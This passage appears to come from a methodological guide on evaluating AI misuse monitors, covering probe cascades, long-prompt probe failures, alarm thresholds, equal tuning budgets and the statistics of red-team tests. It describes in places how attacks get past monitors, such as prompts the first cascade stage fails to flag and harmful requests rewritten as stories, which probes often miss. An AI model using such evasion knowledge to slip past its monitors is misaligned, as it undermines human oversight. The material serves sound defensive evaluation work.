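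Cunningham, Peng and colleagues note that their small-classifier baselines could have been stronger. They trained these classifiers on amounts of data proportional to their size, and using more data, or training a small classifier to imitate a large one, might shift the comparison back in the small classifiers' favor. They also had not let anyone attack the monitors directly. Later red-teaming did this for the probe cascade, but nobody has done the same for a well-trained small classifier with an equal budget.

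They also noticed that a cascade sometimes did slightly better than its expensive second stage alone. The first stage can only remove cases before they reach the second, but this can help if the two make different errors. A lenient first stage then removes many harmless cases that the second would have flagged and few of the harmful ones, so the second stage can use a lower threshold for the same number of false alarms. An attacker can undo this gain by finding prompts that the first stage reliably fails to flag, since the second stage never sees them.

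A probe's budget includes labelled examples as well as the compute to run it, and each new model needs a new probe. In *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, Wu and Wei (2026) compared two probe designs on 20 models, giving both designs the same number of labels, from 32 to a million. The simple design reads one layer at the last token. The other is the all-layer probe from Constitutional Classifiers++. On a model with seven billion parameters, the simple probe has 3,584 weights and the all-layer probe has 100,352.

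The simple probe gets close to its best performance with fewer labels, but the all-layer probe overtakes it when labels are plentiful. The simple probe can therefore be the right choice for a team with a few hundred labels, and the all-layer probe for a team with a hundred thousand. A comparison at a single label count would not have shown this.

Wu and Wei measure error as one minus the AUROC, the chance that a random harmful case scores higher than a random harmless one. Guessing gives an error of 0.5. For the all-layer probe, the error with *D* labels on a model of *N* billion parameters is roughly

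*E*(*N*, *D*) = *E*(*N*) + (0.5 − *E*(*N*)) × *B*/(*B* + *D*√*N*), with *E*(*N*) = *AN*^(−α)

*E*(*N*) is the lowest error possible with a given model, and the fraction at the end is the share of the gap between the error from guessing and *E*(*N*) that remains with a given number of labels. For judging whether statements are true with the Qwen2.5 models, the fitted constants are *A* = 0.15, α = 0.22 and *B* = 3,400. For the model with 7 billion parameters, the formula gives an error of about 0.32 with 1,000 labels and 0.10 with 100,000, where *E*(*N*) is just under 0.10. For the 72-billion-parameter model, it gives an error of about 0.18 with only 1,000 labels.

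Wu and Wei fitted the formula on small models, and it predicted the error on the next larger model to within 0.02 in 72% of cases. They also used it to choose between the two probes. When it picked the wrong one, the extra error averaged only 0.006. A team can therefore settle part of this ablation before collecting any labels for the new model.

### Where probes fail on long inputs

In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind tested probes on a different kind of misuse, requests for help with cyberattacks. They trained the probes on the activations of Gemini 2.5 Flash, using only short prompts for most of them. The test set included prompts of around 900,000 tokens, with a harmful request before, after or among the files of several software projects.

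| Monitor | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged | Weighted test error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, averaging all tokens | 99.1% | 0.5% | 6.18% |
| Attention probe | 87.9% | 0.0% | 3.53% |
| Linear probe, highest moving average | 1.7% | 13.6% | 8.63% |
| New probe, highest ten-token window | 3.0% | 1.2% | 2.64% |
| Attention probe trained on long prompts | 1.3% | 1.2% | 2.38% |
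| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, prompted | 55.4% | 0.2% | 3.71% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted | 6.1% | 0.7% | 2.04% |

The first row has a simple explanation. If a harmful request takes up 100 tokens out of 900,000, it contributes about one part in 9,000 to the average, too little to noticeably change the score. An attention probe learns which tokens to weight more heavily, but over so many tokens its weights are still spread too thinly. Taking the highest score anywhere in the prompt avoids this dilution but causes false positives, because a long harmless prompt has hundreds of thousands of tokens that could each score misleadingly high. The new design uses learned weights to average the scores within each ten-token window, then takes the highest average.

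The differences were much smaller on short attacks. The averaging probe missed 13.7% of them, while the new probe and Gemini 2.5 Flash each missed 8.6%. An experimenter who tested only short prompts would have had little reason to prefer the new design.

Training directly on long prompts also works and gave the lowest error of any probe, but it took 22 times as much compute as training on short ones. The new architecture gets most of the benefit with a small fraction of that training compute. Kramár and colleagues trained each design from 100 random starting points and kept the version that did best on separate validation data. Their cost charts leave out the compute used for this search.

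The ranking is based on the weighted error in the last column, which counts a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a miss. Gemini 2.5 Flash had a lower error than every probe, although the paper says at one point that a probe outperformed all the prompted language models. The probe's advantage is its price, which is more than 10,000 times lower.

Combining the two again worked best. Kramár and colleagues let the probe decide the clear cases in both directions and sent only the uncertain ones to Gemini 2.5 Flash. The error was lowest when Flash judged about 8% of cases. Sending it about 2%, at a fiftieth of the cost of Flash alone, already gave a lower error than Flash alone. The error bars are wide and most of them overlap, so it is safer to conclude that the cascade saves over 90% of the cost with no measurable increase in error. Anthropic's results on stored attacks support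 the same conclusion for another kind of misuse and another family of models, which makes the combined evidence stronger than either result alone.

Both the probes and the language models missed many attacks written to disguise the request. When Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote harmful requests as stories, the new probe missed 42% of them and Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 21%. Kramár and colleagues say that their methods don't significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt.

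### Simple thresholds and more complex alarm rules

A monitor also needs a rule for turning scores into alarms, and this rule can be simple or elaborate. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026), a workshop paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, compared one of each. The simple rule raises an alarm the first time a safety score falls below a fixed threshold λ. The elaborate one is a sequential test, which learns how scores are distributed at each step for safe and unsafe outputs and accumulates evidence as the output grows.

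They set the simple threshold with *n* safe examples. For a false-alarm limit ε, λ is the highest threshold that satisfies

*n*/(*n* + 1) × (share of safe examples flagged) + 1/(*n* + 1) ≤ ε

The added term accounts for chance variation in the sample. With 1,000 safe examples and a 5% limit, the threshold may flag at most 49 of them. The limit then holds on average for new cases that resemble the examples.

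Every rule received the same scores and calibration data, so only the rule differed. On maths solutions and two sets of harmful conversations, the simple threshold caught about as many unsafe outputs as the sequential tests. One sequential test caught the most on one conversation set, and the simple threshold caught the most on the other. The simple threshold raised its alarms earlier on all three datasets, which matters for a system that can stop a model mid-answer.

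The score made far more difference than the rule. For the maths solutions, Schirmer and colleagues replaced a separate checking model with the generating model's own confidence in its words, which takes no extra compute. At a false-alarm rate of about 30%, the share of wrong solutions caught fell from over 90% to about 50%, whichever rule they used. Probes also take almost no extra compute and do much better, probably because they learn from labelled examples of what they have to detect. An operator with spare money should therefore spend it on a better score before trying a more sophisticated rule.

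A monitor with a good overall score can still fail at the threshold an operator needs. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, tried to detect when an agent was about to carry out a planted instruction. One probe had an AUROC of 0.92, which most papers would report as a success. At the threshold fixed beforehand for 5% false alarms, it caught none of the 38 cases in which the agent went on to obey. With two other monitors, thresholds meant to give 10% false alarms gave 19% and 20% on the test cases. AUROC averages over all thresholds, but a production system uses only very strict ones. Anthropic's classifiers, for example, refuse about one request in 2,000. Wu and Wei's error measure has the same weakness as AUROC, so the probe design their formula favours may not be the better one at such a strict threshold.

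Gao also points out that the false-alarm limit has to apply to the unit that matters to the operator, such as a whole task. If a monitor checks an agent ten times during a task, and each check has an independent 5% chance of a false alarm, about 40% of harmless tasks will set off at least one. A pipeline that checks more often than its baseline will appear to miss less but interrupt more harmless tasks, unless the experimenter sets both systems' thresholds by their false-alarm rate per task.

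## Studies that equalise tuning and engineering effort

Matching two safety systems on running cost doesn't equalise the work their developers put into them. Researchers often tune their own system for months and run the baseline as downloaded. *SafeDream* (2026), which presents a system for detecting jailbreaks early, tested five rival guardrails with their default prompts and thresholds. This makes the test easy to repeat, but a default threshold may not suit the test conversations, and an afternoon spent adjusting it could change the result.

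Machine-learning researchers have studied this problem mainly through hyperparameters, the settings a developer chooses before training. The most important is usually the learning rate, which controls how far each update moves the model's weights. In each trial, the developer trains a model with one combination of settings and measures the result, so the number of trials is a rough measure of the tuning budget.

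### Old methods with new tuning

A generative adversarial network (GAN) learns to produce images by trying to fool a second network that tells real images from generated ones. *Are GANs Created Equal?* (Lucic, Kurach and colleagues, 2017) compared seven versions of the method. Each version had the same basic network and was tested with 100 random combinations of settings on each of four image sets. The table shows the distance between generated and real images for four of the seven versions (lower is better).

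| Version | MNIST (digits) | Fashion-MNIST (clothes) | CIFAR-10 (objects) | CelebA (faces) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original GAN | 6.8 | 26.5 | 58.5 | 55.0 |
| WGAN | 6.7 | 21.5 | 55.2 | 41.3 |
| WGAN GP | 20.3 | 24.5 | 55.8 | 30.0 |
| BEGAN | 13.1 | 22.9 | 71.4 | 38.9 |

WGAN GP was the best of the seven GANs on faces and the worst on digits. Lucic and colleagues found no evidence that any version consistently beats the original. That claim is slightly too strong, since WGAN beat the original on all four datasets, though only by 0.1 on digits. Their more useful finding here is that a weaker version with many trials could beat a stronger one with few, so a best score means little without the number of trials.

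Melis, Dyer and Blunsom (2017), in *On the State of the Art of Evaluation in Neural Language Models*, used the same automatic tool to tune the LSTM (a 1997 design) and two then-recent designs. The tool ran about 1,500 trials for one of the models. The scores are perplexities, which measure how badly a model predicts text, and come from models with 24 to 28 million parameters.

| Design | Earlier published result | After the same tuning |
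|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 69.0 | 58.3 |
| Recurrent highway network | 65.4 | 62.2 |
| NAS (a design found by automated search) | 64.0 | 59.7 |

The LSTM, the oldest design, went from last place to first. Melis and colleagues treat a gap of 1.0 as reliable, so its lead over NAS is small but probably real. They think the highway network gained least because its inventors had already tuned it more thoroughly. They call such extra tuning nearly unavoidable when someone develops a new model.

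*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) compared standard training with eight methods designed to help image classifiers handle kinds of image missing from their training data, such as sketches after training on photographs. The study used seven image sets, gave each method 20 random tuning trials per test, and repeated the whole process three times. Standard training averaged 67.0% accuracy, while the specialised methods' averages ranged from 65.5% to 67.2%.

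Standard training also beat the best published results, which Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz attribute to a bigger network and stronger data augmentation (training on altered copies of the images) as well as tuning. They accept that rival methods might improve with the same changes. *ERM++* (2023) tuned standard training further and outperformed the specialised methods published in the meantime.

The study also shows how much a developer can gain by choosing settings on the test data. IRM, a specialised method, scored 66.0% when Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz chose its settings on held-out training data, and 69.2% when they chose them on data from the test domain. Researchers who tuned IRM on the test domain but standard training on held-out training data would report a gain of 2.2 points for IRM. With both tuned on the test domain, IRM led by 0.3 points.

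### Where the finding stands

Studies of LoRA, which adapts a language model by training only small matrices added to it, have repeatedly found similar results. *Learning Rate Matters* (Lee, Ko and colleagues, 2026) looked at 64 papers proposing or studying improved versions of LoRA and found that 46 reported results at a fixed learning rate. When Lee, Ko and colleagues tuned nine of these versions and plain LoRA, the best scores were within 1% to 2% of one another. The best learning rates differed by as much as a factor of ten, so a test at one shared rate favours whichever method that rate suits. *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* (2026) also found that several versions lead at low learning rates, but that the lead fades as plain LoRA nears its best setting.

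But methods can still differ after equal tuning. *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur* (Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues, 2025) compared eight methods that train a model on pairs of better and worse answers, trying at least 24 combinations of settings for each. One method, ASFT, had lacked a setting that most of the others had, and adding it raised ASFT's win rate on a summarising task by 43.4 percentage points. On a model with three billion parameters, the tuned methods were hard to tell apart. On one with eight billion, the four methods that compare the two answers directly won 19.0% to 21.5% of contests on a set of hard requests, while the four that score each answer separately won 13.5% to 17.3%. If the methods were ranked at random, the four that compare answers directly would take the top four places about 1.4% of the time (1 in 70).

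Results for optimizers, the algorithms that update a model's weights, are similarly mixed. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (2025) compared 11 optimizers and found that the best speedup over the standard choice, AdamW, shrank to 1.1 times for models with 1.2 billion parameters. In *Optimizers for Diffusion Models* (2026), a tuned AdamW was unbeaten on two of four tasks, but two other optimizers clearly beat it on a third.

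Ordinary training may be the baseline that most needs tuning in safety research. Adapting a model to a new task can weaken its refusals even when the training data is harmless, and researchers have proposed many defences against this. In *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning*, Kim, Kwak and colleagues (2025) reduced unsafe responses from 16% to about 5% just by choosing better training settings, so a new defence should have to beat 5%.

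A few trials may not be enough to tune a rival defence. In *Defending MoE LLMs against Harmful Fine-Tuning via Safety Routing Alignment* (2025), the experimenters picked the least harmful setting of each rival that cost at most one point of accuracy. They tried three settings of a defence called Antidote on one task:

| Antidote setting | Harmfulness score | Accuracy lost (points) |
|---|---|---|
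| 0.02 | 45 | 0.0 |
| 0.03 (chosen) | 40 | 0.6 |
| 0.04 | 18 | 1.2 |

The rule excluded a setting that was less than half as harmful because it lost 0.2 points more than allowed. A fourth trial at 0.035 might have made Antidote look far better. By contrast, *Model Collapse Is Not a Bug but a Feature in Machine Unlearning* (2025) tests 100 settings for each method of removing knowledge from a model and runs each setting five times.

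In *Preemptive Detection and Steering of LLM Misalignment via Latent Reachability* (2025), two new methods for steering a model away from harmful answers still did much better than an older one after a similar amount of tuning. The researchers chose all the settings on the test set, which inflates the scores, but the older method had the same advantage.

Attacks need tuning as well, because a badly tuned attack makes every defence look strong. *TamperBench* (2026) allows 40 trials for each model-attack pair and discards settings that damage the model's general ability too much.

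For agent scaffolds, how developers divide the tuning budget can matter more than its size. In *Where Does Harness-Optimization Value Live?*, Nguyen, Tan and colleagues (2026) automatically tuned an agent's instructions with a budget of 64 practice runs. Tuning the instructions as a single text left the success rate on household tasks at 64.2%, the same as with no tuning. Splitting them into four parts with 16 runs each gave 65.7%, because 16 runs were too few for the optimizer to accept any change. Spending 32 runs on the self-correction part alone raised the success rate to 76.1%.

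That result comes from one small model and 134 test tasks, and 64 runs on the same part gave only 72.4%. Nguyen and colleagues also had to find which part to tune. If each of the four separate tests used 32 runs, the search took 128 runs, twice the budget of the methods it beat.

### The expected best score

Some systems work reasonably well with almost any settings, and others do well only after a long search. Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2019), in *Show Your Work*, therefore recommend plotting the score that a developer can expect from the best of *n* trials. Suppose the developer draws settings at random, and let *F*(*v*) be the share of settings that score *v* or less. The best of *n* trials scores *v* or less only if all *n* do, which has probability *F*(*v*)ⁿ. This gives

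expected best score = Σ *v* × [*F*(*v*)ⁿ − *F*₋(*v*)ⁿ]

where the sum runs over all possible scores and *F*₋(*v*) is the share of settings that score strictly less than *v*.

In an invented example, half the possible settings of a simple monitor catch 80% of attacks and the other half catch 84%. A pipeline is more sensitive to its settings, and three-quarters of them catch 70% while one-quarter catch 90%. If the pipeline's developer tries four settings, the chance that none of them catches 90% is 0.75⁴ = 0.316, so the expected best score is 0.316 × 70 + 0.684 × 90 = 83.7.

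| Trials | Simple monitor | Pipeline |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 82.0 | 75.0 |
| 2 | 83.0 | 78.8 |
| 4 | 83.8 | 83.7 |
| 5 | 83.9 | 85.3 |
| 10 | 84.0 | 88.9 |
| 20 | 84.0 | 89.9 |

The monitor does better than the pipeline with up to four trials each, and worse with five or more. Researchers who gave the pipeline 20 trials and the monitor one would report a gain of 7.9 points for the pipeline. With 20 trials each, the gain is 5.9 points. A team with time for only two trials would do about four points worse with the pipeline than with the monitor.

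Dodge and colleagues found a reversal like this on a sentiment-classification task. Logistic regression, a simple statistical method, had a higher expected score than a neural network with fewer than about ten trials, and a lower one with more. But training the network took 39 seconds on a graphics processor, while training logistic regression took 1.56 seconds on an ordinary processor, so in the same total time logistic regression could have had 25 times as many trials.

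The curve can also reveal unequal tuning effort in published work. Dodge and colleagues re-tuned four models from a paper on textual reasoning and counted how many random trials each needed, on average, to match its published score. The simplest baseline needed two, and the paper's new model needed 20.

Drawing the curve takes no extra training if the developer has kept the score of every trial. In *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work*, Tang, Lee and colleagues (2020) proved that the estimate is biased and tends to come out too low. In a follow-up, Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2021) found that biased estimators nevertheless led to the fewest wrong conclusions about which model was better. *Show Your Work with Confidence* (2023) adds confidence bands, which show whether there were enough trials to separate two curves.

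### Engineering time as a budget

Besides tuning a safety system, engineers have to build it, connect it to the service and keep it running. The staff on call also have to understand it well enough to find out why it let an attack through. The figures below are invented and are given in engineer-weeks over the first year.

| Work | Simple monitor | Pipeline |
|---|---|---|
| Building | 2 | 8 |
| Connecting it to the service | 0.5 | 2 |
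| Teaching the staff | 0.5 | 2 |
| Routine upkeep | 1 | 6 |
| Adjusting to three new versions of the protected model | 1.5 | 6 |
| Total | 5.5 | 24 |

An equal-budget test would give the simple monitor's engineers the remaining 18.5 weeks. They could use the time to label more attacks, rewrite the prompt or study the monitor's mistakes.

It is easy to forget the work of adjusting a safety system to new versions of the model it protects. *UnlearningSoup* (2026) reports that settings tuned for removing knowledge from one model often fail on another, so repeated tuning is a large part of the work in practice. Melis and colleagues measured the same effect when they switched text collections. An LSTM with its old settings had a perplexity of 76.3 on the new collection, and re-tuning lowered that to 65.9. Without re-tuning, it would have done worse than either of the newer designs.

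The work needed to adapt a safeguard to a new model also depends on the type of safeguard. *SoK* (2025), a survey of jailbreak guardrails, includes several that use the protected model's internal features. Like probes, these generally need retraining when that model changes. A text-only classifier can stay in place, but its engineers should still check its thresholds because the new model may phrase its answers differently.

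Extra engineering sometimes improves performance very little. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) compares scaffolds for software-repair agents. With Claude Opus 4.5, a scaffold of about 100 lines solved 76.8% of the tasks, and a full framework solved 77.6%.

### Logging and capping effort

A useful log records hours by type of work, the number of settings tried and every evaluation on the development cases. It should include abandoned ideas, because failed attempts are part of the effort needed to build a working pipeline. It should also list what each system inherited, such as existing code or labelled data. Developers should repeat important runs too, because *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues, 2025) found that trivial changes to a training setup can noticeably shift a model's safety scores.

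The most direct way to cap effort is to give two teams the same number of weeks, one to build the pipeline and the other to improve the baseline. Both teams use the same development cases, and their systems are compared on a final test set that neither team has seen. The organiser should assign engineers at random, or at least make sure the baseline team wants its system to win, perhaps by offering a bonus for the better system.

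One team per design is rarely enough to tell which design is better. Suppose scores from teams working on the same design have a standard deviation of 3 points. The difference between two single teams then has a standard deviation of √(3² + 3²), or 4.2 points, so a 2-point win is weak evidence that the winning pipeline has the better design. Averaging over 18 teams per design would reduce this to 1 point, but few organisations could afford that. A cheaper option is for one group to spend equal time on each system and then have outsiders try to improve the baseline.

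### When AI agents do the building

If AI agents write and tune the code, running 18 teams becomes realistic, because an experimenter can start as many copies of the same agent as the budget allows. Research on automatic scaffold design already uses matched limits. *Causal Improvement Graph for Agentic Harness Optimization* (2026) starts competing methods from the same scaffold, gives them the same evidence and, in its most closely matched tests, lets each evaluate eight candidates. The same protocol could give a baseline and a pipeline equal development effort. Agents may still be better at improving familiar designs, so giving each system the same number of copies may not equalise the skill applied to it.

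Counting evaluations leaves out part of the work. *HarnessForge* (2026) counts practice runs but excludes the cost of the agent that writes the scaffolds, which it treats as overhead. That is fair enough when every method uses the same agent to a similar extent, but a method whose agent thinks ten times as long gets the extra thinking free. *Better Harnesses, Smaller Models* (2026) includes both activities in its budget:

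*B* = Σ (cost of analysing failures + cost of evaluating fixes)

summed over the rounds of improvement. Its experimenters found that the quality of the diagnosis was the bottleneck, since more evaluation helps only if the agent proposes good fixes. They also recommend several independent searches over a single long one, and a log of past edits so that the agent doesn't keep rediscovering the same fix.

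These budgets cover building and testing but leave out the human work that follows. If agents cut the time for building and connecting in the invented example above by 80% and changed nothing else, the pipeline's total would fall from 24 weeks to 16 and the monitor's from 5.5 to 3.5. The gap would shrink from 18.5 weeks to 12.5, but the pipeline would still take more than four times as much work as the monitor, and 14 of its 16 weeks would go to upkeep, new model versions and teaching the staff.

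Agents may also reduce the costs of review and upkeep. But someone still has to check that a safety component does what its developers intended, and reviewing code that nobody on the team wrote could easily take longer than reviewing a colleague's. Until an operator has measured this, it makes sense to log review and upkeep separately and not assume that they fall along with the cost of building.

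### Whether a new design deserves extra effort

Developers of a new system can object that equal effort isn't fair, because the baseline has already had years of refinement. Dodge and colleagues concede that researchers often can't measure how much past experience has gone into a popular method's settings. *When Is an LLM Worth It for Hyperparameter Optimization?* (2026) shows how valuable such experience can be. A default chosen by hand produced the 88.7% that a language model seemed to reach on its first attempt at proposing settings, and the model's own proposals added at most 0.4 points. Borrowed settings can also hurt a new method, and *Navigating LLM Valley* (2026) warns of this for optimizers tested with AdamW's settings.

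An operator, though, doesn't have to repeat the baseline's past refinement, so equal future effort is the right comparison when deciding what to deploy. That refinement may also have been less thorough than its length suggests. The LSTM was 20 years old when Melis and colleagues improved on its published results by more than ten points.

The objection has more force when the study is meant to decide which design to develop further. A learning curve over effort can help with that decision. Each team tests its system on the development cases every two weeks, and the organiser plots the scores against the hours spent. Suppose the baseline scores 90, 91, 91.3 and 91.4 after two, four, six and eight weeks, and the pipeline scores 80, 86, 89 and 90.5. The baseline is ahead but has nearly stopped improving. The pipeline's gains are halving each time, and if that continues, it will overtake the baseline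 before week 12 and level off at about 92.

That would justify giving both teams another four weeks and then testing on fresh cases, but not reporting the pipeline as better at week eight, since the forecast depends on only four points. If both curves had levelled off by week eight with the baseline ahead, the argument about years of refinement would have little support left.

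## How to read a small gain

In the invented example, the pipeline misses 6% of attacks and the simple monitor, called three times for the same budget, misses 7%. An experimenter sees only test counts, not these true rates. With 1,000 separate attacks on each system, the counts would average 60 and 70 misses, and chance alone often produces a gap of that size. The experimenter therefore has to determine first whether the one-point gain is real, and then whether it is worth having.

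### How many attacks the test needs

Experimenters commonly plan for 80% power at the 5% level. If the gain is real, such a test has an 80% chance of detecting it. If there is no gain, it has a 5% chance of reporting a difference anyway. The number of attacks follows from a formula given by Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, which for a single run of each system comes to

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × *V*/δ²

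Here δ is the gain to detect (0.01), *V* is the variance of the difference between the two systems' results, and the two constants correspond to the 5% significance level and 80% power.

If each system is tested on different attacks, *V* is 0.06 × 0.94 + 0.07 × 0.93 = 0.1215, and the test needs about 9,500 attacks per system, or 19,000 in all. If both systems are tested on the same attacks, only the attacks that one system stops and the other misses show which is better. Suppose 2% of the attacks get past the simple system but not the pipeline, and 1% get past the pipeline but not the simple system, for a total of 3%. Then *V* is 0.03 − 0.01² = 0.0299, and about 2,350 shared attacks are enough.

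Sharing attacks saves this much only because the two systems mostly miss the same ones. If their misses were independent, they would disagree on about 12% of attacks, and the test would need about 9,500 shared attacks. A pilot run can estimate how often the systems disagree before the number of attacks is fixed.

The standard test for shared attacks is McNemar's, which compares the two kinds of disagreement. If the pipeline alone stops 47 of the 2,350 attacks and the simple system alone stops 24, the test statistic is

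(47 − 24)/√(47 + 24) = 2.7

which gives a *p*-value of about 0.006. Statistics packages offer several versions of the test. According to *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, the "exact conditional" version has considerably less power than the plain formula above, so it is a poor choice when attacks are scarce.

Repeated runs also help when attacks are scarce, because a language model may give different verdicts on the same input. In one of Miller's examples, with 198 questions, sampling each model ten times per question instead of once reduces the smallest detectable difference from 13.2 points to 7.5. Repeated runs average out only the models' own randomness, so they can't make up for a narrow selection of questions.

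Measuring a gain this small also requires precise thresholds. If the experimenter sets each system to flag 10 of 2,000 harmless requests, the true false-alarm rate could be from about 0.24% to 0.92%. Two systems that seem to match could then differ enough in strictness to create or hide a one-point gain. With 500 flags in 100,000 requests, the range narrows to 0.46–0.55%.

### Repeated attackers and repeated tests

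The figure of 2,350 assumes independent attacks, but red-teamers reuse ideas that work. If each attacker contributes *m* attacks, and the differences between the systems have a correlation of ρ within one attacker's batch, the required number grows by a factor called the design effect:

1 + (*m* − 1)ρ

Suppose 94 attackers send 25 attacks each, and ρ is 0.1. The design effect is 3.4, so the 2,350 attacks carry about as much information as 690 independent ones. The experimenter would need about 8,000 attacks from 320 people to restore the planned power. Asking the same 94 people for more attacks wouldn't be enough, because no matter how many they send, their attacks can't carry more information than 94/0.1 = 940 independent ones.

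Clustering in real data can be worse than this. Miller examined a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages and found that the correct standard error was three times the naive one. *Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* (2026), a study of coding models, ran 36 tasks 13 times each. It found design effects from 2.4 to 12.4 and concluded that its original power calculation no longer applied. At 12.4, the 468 pairs of runs for a model gave about as much information as 38 independent pairs, barely more than the 36 tasks.

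A simple remedy is to resample whole clusters when calculating the confidence interval, which the Python library *evalci* (2026) does automatically. For a red-team test, this means repeatedly drawing attackers at random, each with their full batch of attacks, and recalculating the gain each time.

Testing many variants raises the chance of a false positive. If a pipeline had ten components and none of them did anything, ten independent ablation tests would have a 40% chance of producing at least one result at the 5% level. To account for this, Holm's correction multiplies the smallest *p*-value by the number of tests, the next smallest by one fewer, and so on. If the *p*-value of 0.006 were the smallest of ten, it would become 0.06, above the usual cut-off of 0.05. Planning for ten tests at the strictest level raises the number of shared attacks needed from 2,350 to about 4,000. Naming one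 main comparison in advance and treating the others as exploratory requires fewer attacks.

### When nothing gets through

For the most harmful attacks, a test may record no misses. If the true miss rate is *p*, the chance of seeing none in *n* independent attacks is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*, known as the rule of three. After 3,000 attacks without a miss, the experimenter can be 95% confident that the miss rate is below 0.1%. A service that faces 2,000 such attacks a year could still let through up to two of them on average. If both the pipeline and the simple system record no misses, the test hasn't shown that they are equally safe, because one could let through two attacks a year and the other none.

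Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how much a test run without failures should change someone's mind. Suppose a system fails on either 0.1% or 0.05% of prompts. A run of 520 prompts without a failure is 0.77 times as likely under the higher rate as under the lower, which is very weak evidence for the lower rate. If the two possible rates are 1% and 0.5%, the same result is about 0.07 times as likely under the higher rate, which is fairly strong evidence for the lower one.

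Kaur also warns against counting an adaptive attacker's prompts as separate trials. A red-teamer who sends 100 prompts, each based on the reply to the last, has run one trial. If ten red-teamers all fail to break a system, the 95% upper limit on the share of red-teamers who would succeed is 26%, even if the ten sent thousands of prompts between them. Anthropic's red-team counts have the same weakness.

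### Four results and what to do after each

A significant *p*-value shows only that the gain is probably not zero. To decide whether the gain is large enough, the experimenter has to compare the whole confidence interval with the smallest worthwhile gain. This table uses invented intervals and a hypothetical operator who set the smallest worthwhile gain at two points.

| Result | 95% interval for the pipeline's gain (points) | What to do |
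|---|---|---|
| Gain above the smallest worthwhile gain | 2.3 to 4.1 | Adopt the pipeline, if the gain survives adaptive attackers |
| Real gain below it | 0.3 to 1.7 | Keep the simple system and study the attacks that only the pipeline stopped |
| Equivalence | −0.6 to 0.8 | Keep the simple system and stop testing |
| Inconclusive | −0.5 to 2.5 | Test more, or decide without claiming a result |

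The test with 47 and 24 disagreements gives an interval of about 0.3 to 1.7 points, so for this operator the gain is real but too small to be worthwhile. An operator whose smallest worthwhile gain was half a point would have to call the same test inconclusive, despite its *p*-value of 0.006, because the interval includes gains both below and above half a point. Showing that a true gain of one point is larger than half a point takes about 9,400 shared attacks, four times as many as showing that it is larger than zero.

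A small but real gain can suggest how to improve the simple monitor. The 47 attacks that only the pipeline stopped may have something in common, such as a language or a file format. If so, adding a line about it to the simple monitor's prompt might help the monitor catch many of them, and the experimenter can test this on new attacks.

*NOLLI* (2026), a puzzle benchmark in English and Korean, also shows that a real gain may not be a worthwhile one. Four models did significantly better in one language than in the other, but by at most 4.8 points, well within the 10-point limit chosen for practical equivalence.

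Experimenters often mistake an inconclusive test for evidence that two systems are equivalent. *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results* (Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner, 2026) points out that a non-significant result can mean either that there is no meaningful difference or that the test was too small or noisy to detect one. *PresenceBench* (2026), which tests how language models adapt to a user's state, includes an inconclusive safety comparison. With an added orchestration layer, 6 of 72 responses failed a minimum safety standard, compared with 1 of 72 for the plain model. The failure rate was 6.9 points higher with the layer, with an interval from −0.6 to 15.7, so the layer might be slightly beneficial or seriously harmful. *PresenceBench* rightly claims neither. About 150 responses per version would have given an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 6.9 points.

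Equivalence needs its own test, usually a pair of one-sided tests. One rules out that the pipeline is better by the chosen margin, and the other rules out that it is worse by that margin. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026) audited 16 claims that a compressed model performs as well as its original, and none had set a margin in advance. In Singh's own comparison of two compression methods on 1,000 maths problems, the scores differed by 0.58 points, but the two models disagreed on 17.66% of the problems. Singh calculates that showing equivalence within two points would take 2,730 problems, but the formula gives each of the two tests 80% power, so the chance of passing both is only 60%. Raising that chance to 80% would take about 3,780 problems.

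After an inconclusive test, the operator should weigh the cost of more testing against the cost of a wrong choice. If 7,000 more attacks cost $10 each, the $70,000 is well spent on a decision that commits $400,000 a year. The experimenter should set the number of extra attacks before running them, since checking after every batch and stopping at the first significant result produces too many false positives. If more attacks aren't available, the operator has to decide on other grounds and should record the test as inconclusive.

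### Replacing a pipeline with a simpler system

An operator who already runs a pipeline may want to know whether a simpler system would work nearly as well. Medical researchers face the same question when a new drug is cheaper or easier to take than the standard one. They use non-inferiority trials, which test whether a new product is "not unacceptably worse" than the existing one (Schumi and Wittes, 2011, *Through the looking glass*).

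Suppose the operator would accept up to two more misses per 100 attacks in exchange for a simpler system. The test has to show that the simple system's miss rate is less than two points above the pipeline's. If the true difference is one point, the test has to distinguish one point from two, which takes about 1,850 shared attacks with a one-sided test at the 5% level. If the two systems were equal, about 460 would be enough. If the true difference is one point but the operator would accept only half a point, no number of attacks could show that the simple system is within the margin, since it is worse by more than that.

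An equivalence test would be unsuitable here because it rejects a replacement that is better as well as one that is worse. *AltRA-Test* (2026) simulates a test of whether a language model can replace human annotators. In those simulations, a better model passed in 98.4% of runs under a non-inferiority rule but in only 3.0% under an equivalence rule.

A replacement can be measurably worse and still pass a non-inferiority test. *A clinician's guide to the assessment and interpretation of noninferiority trials* describes a case where the confidence interval lies entirely between zero and the margin, which makes a treatment both inferior and non-inferior. The simple system is in this position with a margin of two points. So the operator has to be able to justify the margin, which matters more than the test.

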